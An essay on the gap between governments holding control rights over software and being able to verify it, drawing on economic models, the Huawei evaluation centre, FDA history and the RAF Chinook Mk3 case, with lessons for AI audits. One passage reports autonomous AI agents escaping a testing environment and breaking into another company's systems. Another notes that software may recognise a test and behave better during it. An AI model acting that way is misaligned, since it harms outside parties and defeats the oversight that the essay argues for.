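# Why governments acquire control rights before they can verify what they bought

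## What a government gets when it buys software: rights, access and the ability to check

Private companies write the software that governments depend on in aircraft, voting machines, telephone networks and, increasingly, the AI systems that officials use at their desks. A state that buys or regulates such a product usually gains some legal power over it immediately, such as the right to use it, change it or order it switched off. It still has to find out whether the product does what the supplier promised. Verification means checking, independently of the supplier, that the product has a stated property. With enough verification and other evidence, officials may reach assurance, which is justified confidence in the product.

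In many known cases, governments gained legal power over what they bought years before they first verified it. That order matters for AI now. As Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, New York City, California and the European Union have recently passed laws on audits and related assessments, but auditors and companies still disagree about how much of a model an auditor should see.

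### Three things a buyer may hold

A *control right* is a legal power to own a product, use it, change it, restrict it or stop its use. An *access right* is a legal power to see evidence about the product, such as its test records, the internals of an AI model, or its source code, the human-readable text that a compiler translates into the program that runs. A contract clause can grant either right, but it cannot confer the ability to check, which requires skilled people with tools and time, and a method that works.

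A government can have control rights over software without having access to its source code or being able to check how well it works. Suppose a customs service has forty officers who work in pairs, and two officers can work together only if their languages and clearances match. The service buys a program that reads the list of permitted pairs each morning and forms teams, and the supplier promises that it will always form as many teams as possible. The contract gives the service a permanent licence, a right to modify the program and a right to cancel, but does not mention source code. A year later, supervisors suspect that the program leaves officers idle who could be working. The service can cancel the contract, but it has no access to the source code and no way of telling whether the suspicion is right.

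Suppose one clause were different and the supplier had to hand over the source code on a disc. If nobody at the service could read the programming language or had a suitable compiler, the disc would sit in a cupboard. The service would hold both rights but would have learned nothing new about its rosters.

The first of these gaps is between holding rights to software and receiving it. In American defence buying, the government's standard rights in custom-made technology depend on who paid for its development, and are broad where the state paid and narrow where the company did. Rights and delivery are separate agreements, so paying for development does not entitle a programme to collect the material whenever it likes. Many officials assume it does, and the Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025) lists this among common misconceptions. The guidebook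 calls the rights "useless without delivery", even where the government was the only investor. An older department brochure, *Understanding and Leveraging Data Rights in DoD Acquisitions*, says that the standard contract clauses do not themselves oblige the supplier to deliver any software.

Some arrangements give the government only partial or delayed access. Under an access agreement, officials may look at the material in a repository that the contractor controls. Under escrow, a third party keeps the material until an agreed event, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. Escrow may well protect a buyer worried about repairs ten years from now, but the buyer cannot examine the material to verify the software until that event occurs.

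The gap between having access and being able to check is harder to see in a contract, and the best evidence for it comes from auditors. *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, covers five weapon programmes that received thousands of drawings, manuals and other items from their contractors. Three of the five had nobody reviewing this material full time. In one fighter aircraft programme, two people sampled 5 per cent of each delivery and sent the whole delivery back if they found an error. They rejected about 80 per cent of deliveries because the labels restricting who may use the data were improper. A reviewer can catch a wrong label without knowing whether the drawing itself is correct.

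Money and recruitment would presumably fix much of that, but with AI, the methods needed for checking may not exist yet. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest, they can rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. If they are right, even a government with every relevant right and excellent staff could not buy an audit at those levels.

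Access and ability also overlap more than the definitions suggest, because a checker with too little access can sometimes make up for it with data and computing power, depending on the question. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits by training small neural networks to act as auditors, varying each auditor's size, how much of the model's inner workings it could see and how many queries it could make. More queries and computing helped more than seeing inside the model when the task was to estimate how differently it treated two groups of people, but seeing inside was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Both experiments used small, purpose-built models, so the exact trade-offs probably do not carry over to commercial systems.

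### Four ways to check a program

A government can test a program by running it, but there are often too many possible inputs to try them all. In the customs roster, forty officers make 780 possible pairs, and each pair is either permitted or not, so the number of different morning lists is 2 to the power 780, which has 235 digits. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, described a simpler case, a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying all of them would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right.

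Dijkstra concluded that a tester who sees only a program's inputs and outputs can only sample its behavior, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. He is often quoted as saying that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, since even a thousand right answers don't rule out faults in the cases nobody tried.

Testing can sometimes show that a program has no bugs. As Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a function with a finite set of inputs can be checked by trying them all. A branch office with four customs officers has six possible pairs and therefore 64 possible lists of pairs, which a clerk could check by hand. This counts as proof only if the program always gives the same answer to the same list. Sampling gives weaker, statistical evidence. If the service draws 3,000 lists at random from the kind of mornings it actually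 has and finds no error, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the program fails on fewer than one such morning in a thousand. That is useful for a roster, but much less useful where an adversary picks the inputs or the software can recognise a test and behave better during it.

Reading the source code can reveal some faults that testing would miss. A reader can spot an instruction that skips the last name on every list, or one that does nothing until a certain date and that a reasonable number of tests might never trigger. Dijkstra thought that any convincing demonstration of correctness had to use the program's internal structure, but he worried about the size of programs. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability p to the power N. A program of a thousand components, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, therefore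 has only about a 37 per cent chance of being entirely correct.

Skilled reviewers find many faults by reading code. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), an Oxfordshire laboratory owned by the Chinese telecoms company and overseen by British officials, examines the code of Huawei equipment used in British networks. In 2018 its staff reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the network operators, according to the 2019 report of the HCSEC Oversight Board. But like testing, reading code can reveal faults without showing that none remain, unless the reviewers go as far as a mathematical proof.

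It also raises a problem that testing does not have. People read source code, but the machine runs a binary, a compiled version normally produced by the supplier, which may not match the source. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) describes the remedy. A build is reproducible if the same source code and supporting components always produce a bit-for-bit identical result, whoever does the building and wherever. Independent parties can then compile the code themselves and compare a short fingerprint of the result with that of the supplier's version. If the two differ, the buyer should reject the supplier's copy.

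In practice the comparison often fails for mundane reasons. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, studied how often an outsider using only public records could rebuild 34,005 published software packages from four large public collections. Of the rebuilds that ran to completion, between 53 and 87 per cent matched the published package, depending on the collection, even with some allowance for harmless differences. The main obstacle was working out which version of the source the publisher had used. These packages had public source code, and nobody was trying to prevent the check.

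The British centre had a worse version of the same problem. Its staff were capable and had the code, yet the HCSEC Oversight Board could not be confident that it matched the software running in British networks, because Huawei's build process was too disorderly. Engineers had managed a repeatable build of one product, but no operator could deploy that version. The Board also warned that proving the link between source and binary gives no assurance about quality or security, a limit that applies wherever this check is used. The compiler is another gap in the check. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) points out that developers normally build a compiler with an earlier one that they received as a binary.

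The last kind of check examines a program's result rather than the program itself. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) describes how the makers of LEDA, a software library, adopted this approach. An early version contained a routine that gave wrong answers about some networks. From around 1995 the makers rewrote the library so that each answer came with a *witness*, extra information that lets a much simpler program, the checker, confirm that the answer is correct. Given a valid input x, an output y and a witness w, the checker tests a condition W(x, y, w), and a separate mathematical proof shows that whenever W holds, y is a correct answer for x.

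One of their examples happens to be the customs roster. The witness gives every officer a number, chosen so that each permitted pair either includes someone numbered 1 or joins two people who share the same number, 2 or higher. Every team then uses up either one person numbered 1 or two people from the same group. If n₁ people have the number 1, n₂ have the number 2, and so on, the number of teams can never exceed

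n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …

where the brackets mean rounding down. Take a branch of seven officers. Ana may work with any of three trainees, who may work with nobody else, and the other three officers may all work with one another. The program reports two teams. Its witness gives Ana a 1, the group of three a 2 each and the trainees 0. The limit is 1 + ⌊3/2⌋ = 2, so no better roster exists, and a clerk with a pencil can confirm it without seeing a line of code.

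The clerk's own procedure has to be correct. Abdulaziz and colleagues report that when researchers tried to prove LEDA's checker for this problem correct, they found that it never confirmed that the reported pairs were in the network. It could have accepted a team of two officers whom the rules keep apart. A witness also covers only one result and one property. It can show that today's roster is the best possible even if the program is secretly sending the officers' names abroad. For a property such as "safe to fly", nobody has anything like a witness.

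### Measuring the delay

The *lag* is the time from when a government first holds a control right to the first independent check that works. It is negative if the check came first. Both dates need to be set by a rule so that an author can't choose them to suit the argument.

The delay between acquiring control rights and verifying the software begins when the earliest relevant right takes legal effect. A contract right takes effect at signature, and a statutory right takes effect when the statute begins to apply. The delay ends when someone independent of the supplier first completes a check of a named property of the version in use, using a method that could have produced a result unfavourable to the supplier. Opening a laboratory or receiving the source code does not end the delay. Certification, a formal statement by an authorised body that a product meets a written standard, ends it only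 if the body did some checking of its own.

A single purchase can therefore have several lags, one for each property. If the customs service signs in March 2021 and its newly hired programmers first match the running program to the source code in September 2024, the lag for that property is three and a half years. If the program supplied witnesses, the lag for "no better roster exists" could have been one morning, or negative if the service had tried the program before signing.

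For the British centre, the lag between acquiring rights and being able to verify depends heavily on the starting date. The centre opened in November 2010 under an arrangement between Huawei and the government. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* records that in 2020 Huawei supplied eight product builds whose source code the centre could readily link to equipment in use. That was about ten years after the arrangement, although the staff had been finding vulnerabilities long before. But the arrangement gave the government access more than control. The lag is negative if counted from the statute, because the bill with statutory powers over such equipment was still pending in June 2021.

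The claim to examine is that governments usually acquire rights over software before they can check it, often long before, and that the causes will recur with AI. Lawyers can draft a right to inspect or suspend a product fairly quickly. Checking the product takes longer to arrange because it depends on evidence, staff and sometimes a technique that does not exist yet. Until a check works, the buyer may have formal authority (the right to decide) while the supplier keeps real authority (effective control over the decision) because the supplier has the information. Purchases in which the check came first count against the claim. Purchases in which a long lag did no damage also count against it, since they would make the pattern real but unimportant.

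The evidence is seriously biased because most known cases came to light when something went wrong. Failures lead to inquiries and hearings, whereas an engineer who checks a product properly before anyone signs leaves little record. GAO chose its five programmes from among those with data-rights problems already on record, and it describes the sample as non-generalizable. All five depended on a single supplier for some maintenance, but this is weak evidence about the average programme. A broader Defense Department survey, which GAO also cites, went to more than 200 programmes. Half of those that replied reported that gaps in data or rights had obstructed competition or in-house maintenance, but these problems are different from an inability to verify the software. Failed cases can show how a lag arises and what its consequences are, but not how common it is. Leaving out purchases where no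 check has ever worked would create the opposite bias, because their lag has not ended and the typical lag would look shorter than it is.

Unlike a regulator, a buyer has to bargain for its rights, and its bargaining power is greatest before it signs. Afterwards its position can be very weak. The Department of Defense explains that, under American defence rules, the government must respect a restriction that a contractor asserts until the dispute over it ends, even if the restriction proves unjustified. A regulator doesn't need the company's consent, but it has only the powers that the statute spells out. Goyal and colleagues describe an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. California's law on frontier AI did not require a report, because it covers only a narrow class of "critical safety incidents".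 In the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

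## Why a right to decide can leave the supplier in charge

Governments take control rights partly because nobody can write a complete contract for software. The customs service cannot list in advance every change in the law, every new port and every kind of failure that its roster program will meet. Even if it listed them, no court could establish whether some of them had happened. Economists call such agreements *incomplete contracts*. Aghion, Bloom and Van Reenen (2014), in *Incomplete Contracts and the Internal Organization of Firms*, trace the idea to a 1986 paper by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart. If a contract cannot specify every use of an asset, it has to leave some decisions to one of the parties, and ownership determines which one. The customs service's rights to modify the program and to cancel likewise determine who decides when something comes up that the contract does not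 mention.

A government can hold control rights without knowing enough to decide well. Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. Their model was meant mainly for bosses and subordinates, but it fits a government and its supplier fairly well, since the government has the right to decide and the supplier knows the product.

### Why an uninformed buyer says yes

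In the model, a buyer and a supplier face several options that look alike at first. For the customs service, these might be different ways of upgrading the roster program. One option is best for the buyer and would give it a benefit B. One is best for the supplier, perhaps because it is cheap to build or makes the buyer less likely to switch suppliers. At least one is so bad for the buyer that picking at random is not worth the risk. Doing nothing has a payoff of zero.

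Each side then tries to find out what the options are worth. The buyer succeeds with probability E, at a cost g(E) that rises more and more steeply as E approaches 1. The supplier succeeds with probability e. The overlap of their interests is a, a number between 0 and 1. If the supplier's favourite goes ahead, the buyer can expect aB. In the simplest version, a is the probability that both sides have the same favourite.

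A buyer that learns the values picks its own favourite and gets B, whatever the supplier proposes. If only the supplier learns them, it proposes its own favourite, the buyer approves, and the buyer can expect aB. If neither learns anything, nothing happens. The buyer's expected payoff is therefore

EB + (1 − E)eaB − g(E)

The middle term covers the cases in which the supplier has real authority. The buyer could still refuse, but it would gain nothing, and choosing blindly among the other options could leave it much worse off. Approving brings aB on average, which is more than zero as long as the two sides' interests overlap at all. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and it is the buyer's best move given what it knows.

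The buyer also chooses how hard to look. It should stop when a little more knowledge costs as much as it is worth, which happens when

(1 − ea)B = g′(E)

where g′(E) is the cost of the next small increase in E. The left side shrinks as e and a grow. A buyer that thinks its supplier competent and well-meaning will therefore check less, and reasonably so.

### What the right is worth

Suppose the best upgrade is worth 100 to the customs service, the supplier has a 0.9 chance of knowing its product well enough to propose something, and the overlap is 0.6. Let the cost of learning be 200E², a function chosen only for illustration. The example holds the supplier's effort, e, fixed, although in the full model it responds to the buyer's effort.

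The condition above becomes 46 = 400E, so the service's best choice is E = 0.115, which gives it a payoff of about 56.6. The supplier in effect decides whenever it knows the answer and the service does not, which happens about 80 per cent of the time (0.885 × 0.9).

In the same example, if the service gave up its control right and let the supplier choose whenever the supplier knew the answer, its payoff would be about 54.1, so the right adds only 2.5 points. If learning cost a quarter as much, the right would add about 10. A control right is worth more to a government that can check the product cheaply, so a government that buys the right without that ability gains rather little.

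Now suppose the service believes the overlap is 0.6 when it is really 0.1. The service still checks with E = 0.115 and still approves what it doesn't understand, and its payoff falls to about 16.8.

| Situation | Service's chance of knowing (E) | How often the supplier in effect decides | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap is 0.6, as believed | 0.115 | 80% | 56.6 |
| Service believes 0.6, truth is 0.1 | 0.115 | 80% | 16.8 |
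| Service knows that the overlap is 0.1 | 0.23 | 70% | 19.4 |
| Overlap is 0.6, learning costs a quarter as much | 0.46 | 49% | 64.6 |

Most of the loss comes from the supplier's interests, and fairly little from the service's mistake about them. A service that knew the supplier's true interests would put twice as much effort into checking but still get only 19.4, because checking is expensive. It would also keep approving proposals it could not assess, since an expected 10 is better than nothing. Of the remedies in the table, only cheaper checking helps much.

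A buyer can do worse than the second row shows, because the model assumes that the supplier's preferred option is worth something to the buyer on average. Customers of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, could not safely assume this, because American and German intelligence agencies secretly owned the company.

### Overload, urgency and shared responsibility

Aghion and Tirole show that a buyer loses more control when it has too much to supervise. If the customs service buys ten products and its cost depends on its total effort, its best option is to spread the same total effort of 0.115 over all ten. Its chance of knowing the answer about any one product drops to about 1 per cent, and the suppliers in effect decide 89 per cent of the time. GAO found two reviewers sampling 5 per cent of each delivery to a fighter programme, and they were probably in a similar position.

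Urgency can also leave the supplier in charge. In another version of the model, the buyer can start to investigate only once it has a proposal, and checking delays the benefit. The shorter the product's useful life, the sooner the buyer should stop checking and approve. If the buyer believes its interests overlap enough with the supplier's, it should approve without checking. AI models, which developers replace every few months, would be an extreme case. A deadline can also create this pressure, as American election officials found when federal money for new voting machines came with one. Aghion and Tirole also suggest that a supplier whose preferred option suits the buyer badly might delay its proposal until little time is left, although the delay could arouse suspicion.

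The results on several buyers are mixed. If they share the benefit of one product, each is tempted to leave the checking to the others. With the cost function used above, ten agencies that split the benefit equally have a combined chance of about 10 per cent of learning the answer, against 11.5 per cent for one agency alone. The result reverses if the cost of checking rises steeply enough, because many agencies doing the easy first checks then learn more than one agency attempting the hard ones. If the agencies also want different things, one of them may veto the proposal or investigate it more carefully, but the supplier may also play them off against each other.

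In Aghion and Tirole's model, the buyer can also benefit from losing control, because a supplier that expects to be overruled puts less work into finding good options. They therefore conclude that a sensible organisation will always take on somewhat more than its head can supervise. This benefit matters much more for a development contract, where the supplier still has to find a good design, than for finished software, which the supplier already understands.

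The model's fit to real organisations is less certain. Aghion and colleagues found good evidence for one prediction, that firms delegate more where people trust each other, but they concede that relatively few of the others have been rigorously tested. Information and real authority are hard to measure. For instance, counting how often a boss overrules a subordinate is not enough, because subordinates learn not to propose what the boss would reject. The tests also concern firms, so they are only indirect evidence about governments.

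Researchers have begun to apply the same distinction to AI systems that advise officials and managers. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that draws up the list of options can gain real authority even when a manager signs off every decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats human approval as substantive only if the person approving can inspect the evidence, ask for more checks and overrule the recommendation. Explanations and confidence scores from the system do not reliably make up for the lack of these abilities.

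### Products that nobody can judge by using them

An ordinary buyer who approves a bad proposal finds out later, but with some products the buyer never does. Economists call these products *credence goods*, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses car repair as its standard example. If the car runs again, the owner knows the fault is gone, but not whether the car needed a new engine or only a small adjustment.

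Sellers exploit this. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes an experiment in which one patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists in Switzerland, and 50 of them recommended treatment.

Security software is a credence good because buyers can't tell from using it whether it is secure. To its user, a cipher that an enemy can read appears to work as well as a secure one. Ten years of trouble-free service therefore do nothing to end the lag between acquiring control rights and verifying security.

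Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a market can keep sellers honest under fairly strict conditions. Customers must be alike, be in effect committed to buying from whoever makes the diagnosis, and have one of two protections. Liability makes the seller answer for a repair that is too small to solve the problem. Verifiability, in their sense, lets the customer tell which repair he received, for instance by asking the mechanic for the old part. This is weaker than verification, because a customer who can identify the old part may still not know whether it needed replacing. Liability also does little for a government with a broken cipher, because somebody has to notice the failure before anyone can be held liable.

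Some facts about a product stay hidden however long outsiders observe it. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, call these "Potemkin attributes" and separate them from ordinary credence attributes of AI systems. An organised body can detect bias, for example, by collecting many observations of what a system does. But only inside information reveals how thoroughly the developer tested the system, or whether the developer followed its own ethical rules. This is a strong argument for access rights, because extra data and computing power cannot replace access to that information.

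A further problem is that custom-made products lack the track record that a popular program builds up among its many users. *ForgeSystem* (2026) raises this point about products that AI agents make for a single customer, and it also applies to much government software.

### Why the signature comes first

The model explains why a buyer that cannot check will approve, but not why a government would acquire the right to decide years before it pays for the means to check, even though it could start on both at once.

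Politics is probably a large part of why governments acquire control rights before they can verify what they bought. A minister can sign a contract in months, and everyone can see that it was signed. A laboratory needs a budget that survives several elections, and if it works well there may be no visible result. Voters can see that a law exists but not whether the office that enforces it is any good. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer mention two papers that treat politicians as expert sellers and voters as their customers, one about public works and the other about budgets. Both papers are theoretical, so evidence for this explanation has to come from cases.

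American drug law is a well-documented example. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the drug industry since 1958, but his reform bill was stuck. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept thalidomide, which had caused severe birth defects in Europe, off the American market. Congress passed the bill by October. According to an essay in *Asterisk* by a former FDA employee, which draws on Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, Kefauver's subcommittee had leaked the story to help the bill pass. The new law required drug companies to prove effectiveness through "adequate and well-controlled" studies, but the FDA did not define such a study in its regulations until 1970.

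The last stage of the law took three months, though the fight over the bill had gone on for years before the scandal ended it. The definition took eight years. Junod, in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a history written for the agency, finds the same pattern in the earlier 1938 law. Disasters enlarged the FDA's legal powers, but the methods for judging safety and effectiveness did not keep up.

### The case for taking the right first

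Governments may still be right to acquire control rights before they can verify what they bought. A supplier has little reason to open its files to someone who cannot refuse the product, and few people will pay to develop a test that nobody has to pass.

In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a buyer that knows nothing about its options, one of which would harm it. If the supplier can prove which option is harmful, the buyer can refuse to approve anything until the supplier shows that its proposal is not that one. This works only with *hard* information, which the buyer can verify immediately and at no cost once the supplier hands it over. The witness that proves a roster optimal is close to hard information. A supplier's assurance that its program is secure is *soft* information, and a right to refuse the program does not let the buyer verify it.

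AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) applies a similar argument to AI. Drug companies produce evidence and obey the rules because they cannot sell their drugs without approval, whereas large technology firms can treat fines as a routine annual expense.

The history of drug regulation mostly supports this. Before 1938, the main body evaluating new drugs in the United States was a council of the American Medical Association. The council had no legal power, but it could award a seal and keep advertisements for drugs without one out of the association's journal. Junod records that it wanted clinical studies but could neither fund nor require them. The association ended the scheme in 1955, and its advertising revenue rose sharply.

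The government's own powers over new drugs were weak before 1938. In 1937, an untested liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people because it contained a poisonous solvent. The FDA could seize the stock only because the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product had none. The 1938 law required companies to submit safety data before selling a new drug, but it did not name any test, and a company that heard nothing within 60 days could start selling.

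Even this limited right let Kelsey keep thalidomide off the market by finding the manufacturer's safety data inadequate, without having to show that the drug caused birth defects. The protection was incomplete, because the company had already sent samples to thousands of American doctors. Junod reports that more than a dozen affected babies were probably born in the United States as a result.

The long delay in judging effectiveness did real damage. In an article for the FDA, Linda Bren quotes Robert Temple, a senior official there, as saying that between 1938 and 1962 the agency had little good evidence of benefit to weigh against risk. When the 1962 law first required controlled trials, most people did not know how to run one. The law also made the FDA re-examine more than 3,000 drugs that it had approved on safety alone. The review took more than 20 years, and over 1,100 products came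 off the market, including some that patients had been taking with the government's approval since before the FDA could tell whether they worked.

Once the FDA could check companies' evidence, its legal power let it act on what it found. Under the 1970 regulations, a company that wanted to keep an old drug on sale could not get a hearing without evidence from controlled studies. By the end of 1971, dozens of companies had asked for a hearing, and none had good enough data. Access to trial data also mattered. In 1980 the maker of Anturane, a heart drug, reported a trial of about 1,600 patients in which the drug seemed to prevent sudden death. The published reports did not mention that the company had left out nine patients who died, eight of them on Anturane. The FDA found the omission, and with those patients included there was no evidence of an effect.

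Randomised trials came before the 1962 law. In Britain, Austin Bradford Hill and his colleagues tested streptomycin against tuberculosis by assigning patients to treatment at random, and published the results in 1948. The drug was so scarce and expensive that they could justify leaving some patients without it. According to *Asterisk*, parts of the drug industry had also begun to use randomised trials before 1962, and the FDA's demands then made them standard. The agency later improved the method. From the early 1980s, for instance, it pressed companies to assign patients at random to fixed doses, which showed more clearly how much of a drug people needed.

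Congress was therefore demanding a kind of test that had existed for 14 years. So drug regulation is good evidence that a legal right can spread and refine a known method, but weaker evidence that a right will lead someone to develop a missing one. For the most demanding AI audits, which Brundage and colleagues judge not yet feasible, the important question is whether a right will lead someone to develop the method.

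Demanding tests early can also entrench poor ones. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* argues that the laws of 1938 and 1962 were panicked responses that tied drug development to animal testing. Thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals, so the tests that followed the scandal could have missed the harm that prompted them. Congress is less to blame than this suggests. Junod notes that the 1962 law did not require animal studies, and that a fairly standard set developed under it within a few years. But the risk remains, because an agency that has to demand some test will tend to demand whatever is available.

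The 1962 law also kept a new drug off the market until the FDA approved it, whereas previously the company could sell it if the FDA said nothing. That removes the reason for rubber-stamping in Aghion and Tirole's model, where an uninformed buyer approves because refusing leaves it with nothing. The FDA can wait because it does not need the drug for itself, but an air force that has retired its old aircraft cannot wait as easily for proof that the new ones work. The FDA's delays may still harm patients, and critics in the 1960s and 1970s complained of a "drug lag" because new medicines reached Europeans first.

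## Defence aircraft: bought without the evidence needed to certify the software

When Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) could not verify the software in two new versions of the Chinook, a large transport helicopter made by the American company Boeing, it flew one and kept the other on the ground. The first was the Mk2. The government's own test establishment could not verify the software that controlled the engines, and most of the evidence officials had was worrying, but senior officials put the helicopter into service anyway. The RAF later kept eight of the Mk3 version in storage for years because officials lacked access to the evidence needed to show that the cockpit software was safe.

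### Eight helicopters that met their contract

In July 1995 the Ministry of Defence decided that eight of the 14 Chinooks it was buying should be for special forces, with longer range, night-vision sensors and better navigation. The eight were to cost £259 million, according to *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor. The ministry expected them in service in November 1998.

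The displays for the weather radar and other new systems turned out not to fit in the existing cockpit. The Dutch air force had Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit, but the budget was too small for that, so the ministry settled for a mix of old analogue instruments and new digital displays. No other aircraft had the same combination.

Boeing had delivered all eight aircraft by December 2001, and they met the contract. But the National Audit Office found that the contract did not require anyone to analyse the cockpit software's code and documentation against British defence standards. Officials had assumed they could argue that the cockpit was safe because it was similar to the Dutch one, but this argument failed because the hybrid cockpit was unique.

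The contract also left out 45 of the 100 "essential elements" the ministry had listed for the helicopters. Of the 55 it delivered, 23 came with any Chinook. Some of the missing elements depended on immature technology. The ministry could find no record of why it had not ordered most of the 45, although a shortage of money seems to have been a large part of the reason.

### Why the certifiers wanted the code

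A pilot in cloud cannot see the horizon and has to rely on the instruments. If a software fault freezes a display or makes it show the wrong angle, the crew may not notice in time. British certifiers wanted evidence that such faults would not occur, and their standards called for analysis of the code itself.

Flying the helicopters would have taken far too long to produce that evidence. A typical British military helicopter flew about 400 hours a year, so eight would have flown about 3,200 hours a year between them. To be 95 per cent confident that a dangerous display fault occurs less than once in a million hours (a target chosen only for illustration), testers would need about three million hours without such a fault. That would have taken this fleet more than 900 years. Even a target of less than once in 10,000 hours would have taken more than nine years.

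Without the analysis, the ministry restricted the Mk3 to flying above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and where the pilot could steer using only reference points outside the aircraft. The helicopters could therefore fly only where pilots did not need the unverified displays. These restrictions allowed limited trials but made the helicopters useless for special forces.

The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, blamed the missing source code. The committee's chairman, Edward Leigh, called the decision to buy the aircraft without securing access to the code "appalling" in UK Parliament's *Report on MoD’s Chinook helicopter programme* (2009). He was right that the ministry should have secured access, but that alone might not have been enough. By 2004 one of the main cockpit contractors had offered to share some software data. The National Audit Office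 warned that analysing the software would be slow and expensive and could still fail, because the older cockpit software did not suit the techniques for confirming that a design is robust. To be sure of getting a helicopter it could certify, the ministry would have had to specify software that its certifiers could analyse, and pay for it, before Boeing built anything.

Some people blame the British standards instead. *Whatever happened to the Chinook HC 3s?*, a thread on a pilots' forum, quotes a 2004 report by the same committee, in which the ministry acknowledged that it did not always need source code to be satisfied that an aircraft was safe. The RAF flew the C-17, an American transport aircraft, within American safety limits without independently validating its software. One contributor adds that the Mk3 had duplicate systems and mechanical back-up instruments, and that the certifiers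 had been unable to prove it safe but had never shown it to be dangerous.

The C-17 is evidence that not every unverified purchase ends badly, but it is a weak precedent for the Mk3. The RAF could draw on American experience of the C-17, whereas nobody else had flown with the Mk3's hybrid cockpit. The ministry later changed its airworthiness process to take account of other countries' safety records, provided that a competent foreign body had already certified the systems and British officials examined any differences in how the RAF would use them. The Mk3 as delivered would probably not have met those conditions either.

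### How the cost passed £422 million

For a while the ministry considered scrapping the aircraft. Computer Weekly's *MoD may write off £200m Chinook helicopters* reports that Kevin Tebbit, the ministry's most senior civil servant, told the committee that the aircraft might end up as spare parts. The ministry cut their value by £205 million in its accounts.

In June 2004, after comparing twelve options, the ministry chose a repair plan called Fix to Field, which would make the Mk3s airworthy and still able to fly special operations. Progress then stalled for two reasons, according to the government's reply to the committee in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the Fourth to the Sixth* (2009). The ministry and the companies wanted to get the work right given the project's history, and the first price was unaffordable, so they spent a long time negotiating it down.

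From mid-2006, plans to send more troops to Afghanistan created an urgent need for helicopters. In March 2007 the ministry dropped Fix to Field for a plan called Reversion, which would turn the Mk3s into ordinary transport helicopters close to the Mk2 standard, two years sooner. The ministry skipped a formal investment appraisal, which it said would have taken several months. It also decided before consulting Boeing, because it feared raising doubts about Fix to Field while that plan was still in place. The estimated cost then rose by 70 per cent. The ministry had the formal authority to change the plan, but Boeing knew much more about the likely cost.

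The National Audit Office concluded in 2008 that Reversion would have been unnecessary if the ministry had moved faster on Fix to Field. Flight International reported that the auditors considered the abandoned plan £85 million more expensive but "well planned, technically mature, and affordable".

They put the total cost at about £422 million. A *Guardian* summary of their figures, reproduced on the pilots' forum, shows roughly how it grew. It lists £112 million for the conversion, £32.3 million for night-vision equipment on other Chinooks and £17.25 million for cancelling Fix to Field. Added to the original £259 million, these come to about £421 million. In the summary, the conversion cost more than doubles from £53 million, but the committee gave a rise of 70 per cent, so the two probably count different things. The committee divided the total by eight to get £52.5 million per helicopter.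 That slightly overstates the cost of each Mk3, since the night-vision equipment went to other aircraft.

The first converted helicopter flew in July 2009. The ministry had abandoned the hybrid cockpit instead of certifying it, so the lag that began with the 1995 order never ended for that software.

Keeping the Mk3s on the ground avoided an unknown risk from their software but exposed troops and crews to other risks. The committee found that troops in Afghanistan had fewer helicopters and made more dangerous journeys by road. Special forces used Mk2s with a bolt-on night-vision package that made the aircraft harder to fly, and the military's own helicopter command rated the package a key safety risk. The ministry replied that helicopter numbers had met commanders' needs until mid-2006, and that the package let crews fly important missions they would not otherwise have attempted.

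In 2009 the ministry promised not to sign contracts until it had arranged access to essential source code or found another way to assure safety. It also said it would count a refusal of access against a bidder. But it noted that foreign governments' export controls might restrict the access it could get, which matters for a country that buys many of its aircraft from the United States.

### What an American licence permits

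The American government has faced a related problem with its own suppliers. Under its defence rules, its rights in custom-made software and in technical data, such as drawings and manuals, depend mainly on who paid for development.

| Type of right | Who usually paid | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | The government | Use, change, copy and disclose the material for any purpose, and let anyone else do the same |
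| Government-purpose | Both | Use it freely inside the government and give it to other companies for government work, but not for their commercial business; normally becomes unlimited after five years |
| Restricted (software) | The company | Run it on one computer at a time, keep back-up copies and modify it, with only narrow rights to show it to other companies |
| Limited (technical data) | The company | Use it inside the government, but generally not to manufacture the item or to share with other companies |

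Commercial software usually comes with the company's ordinary licence instead.

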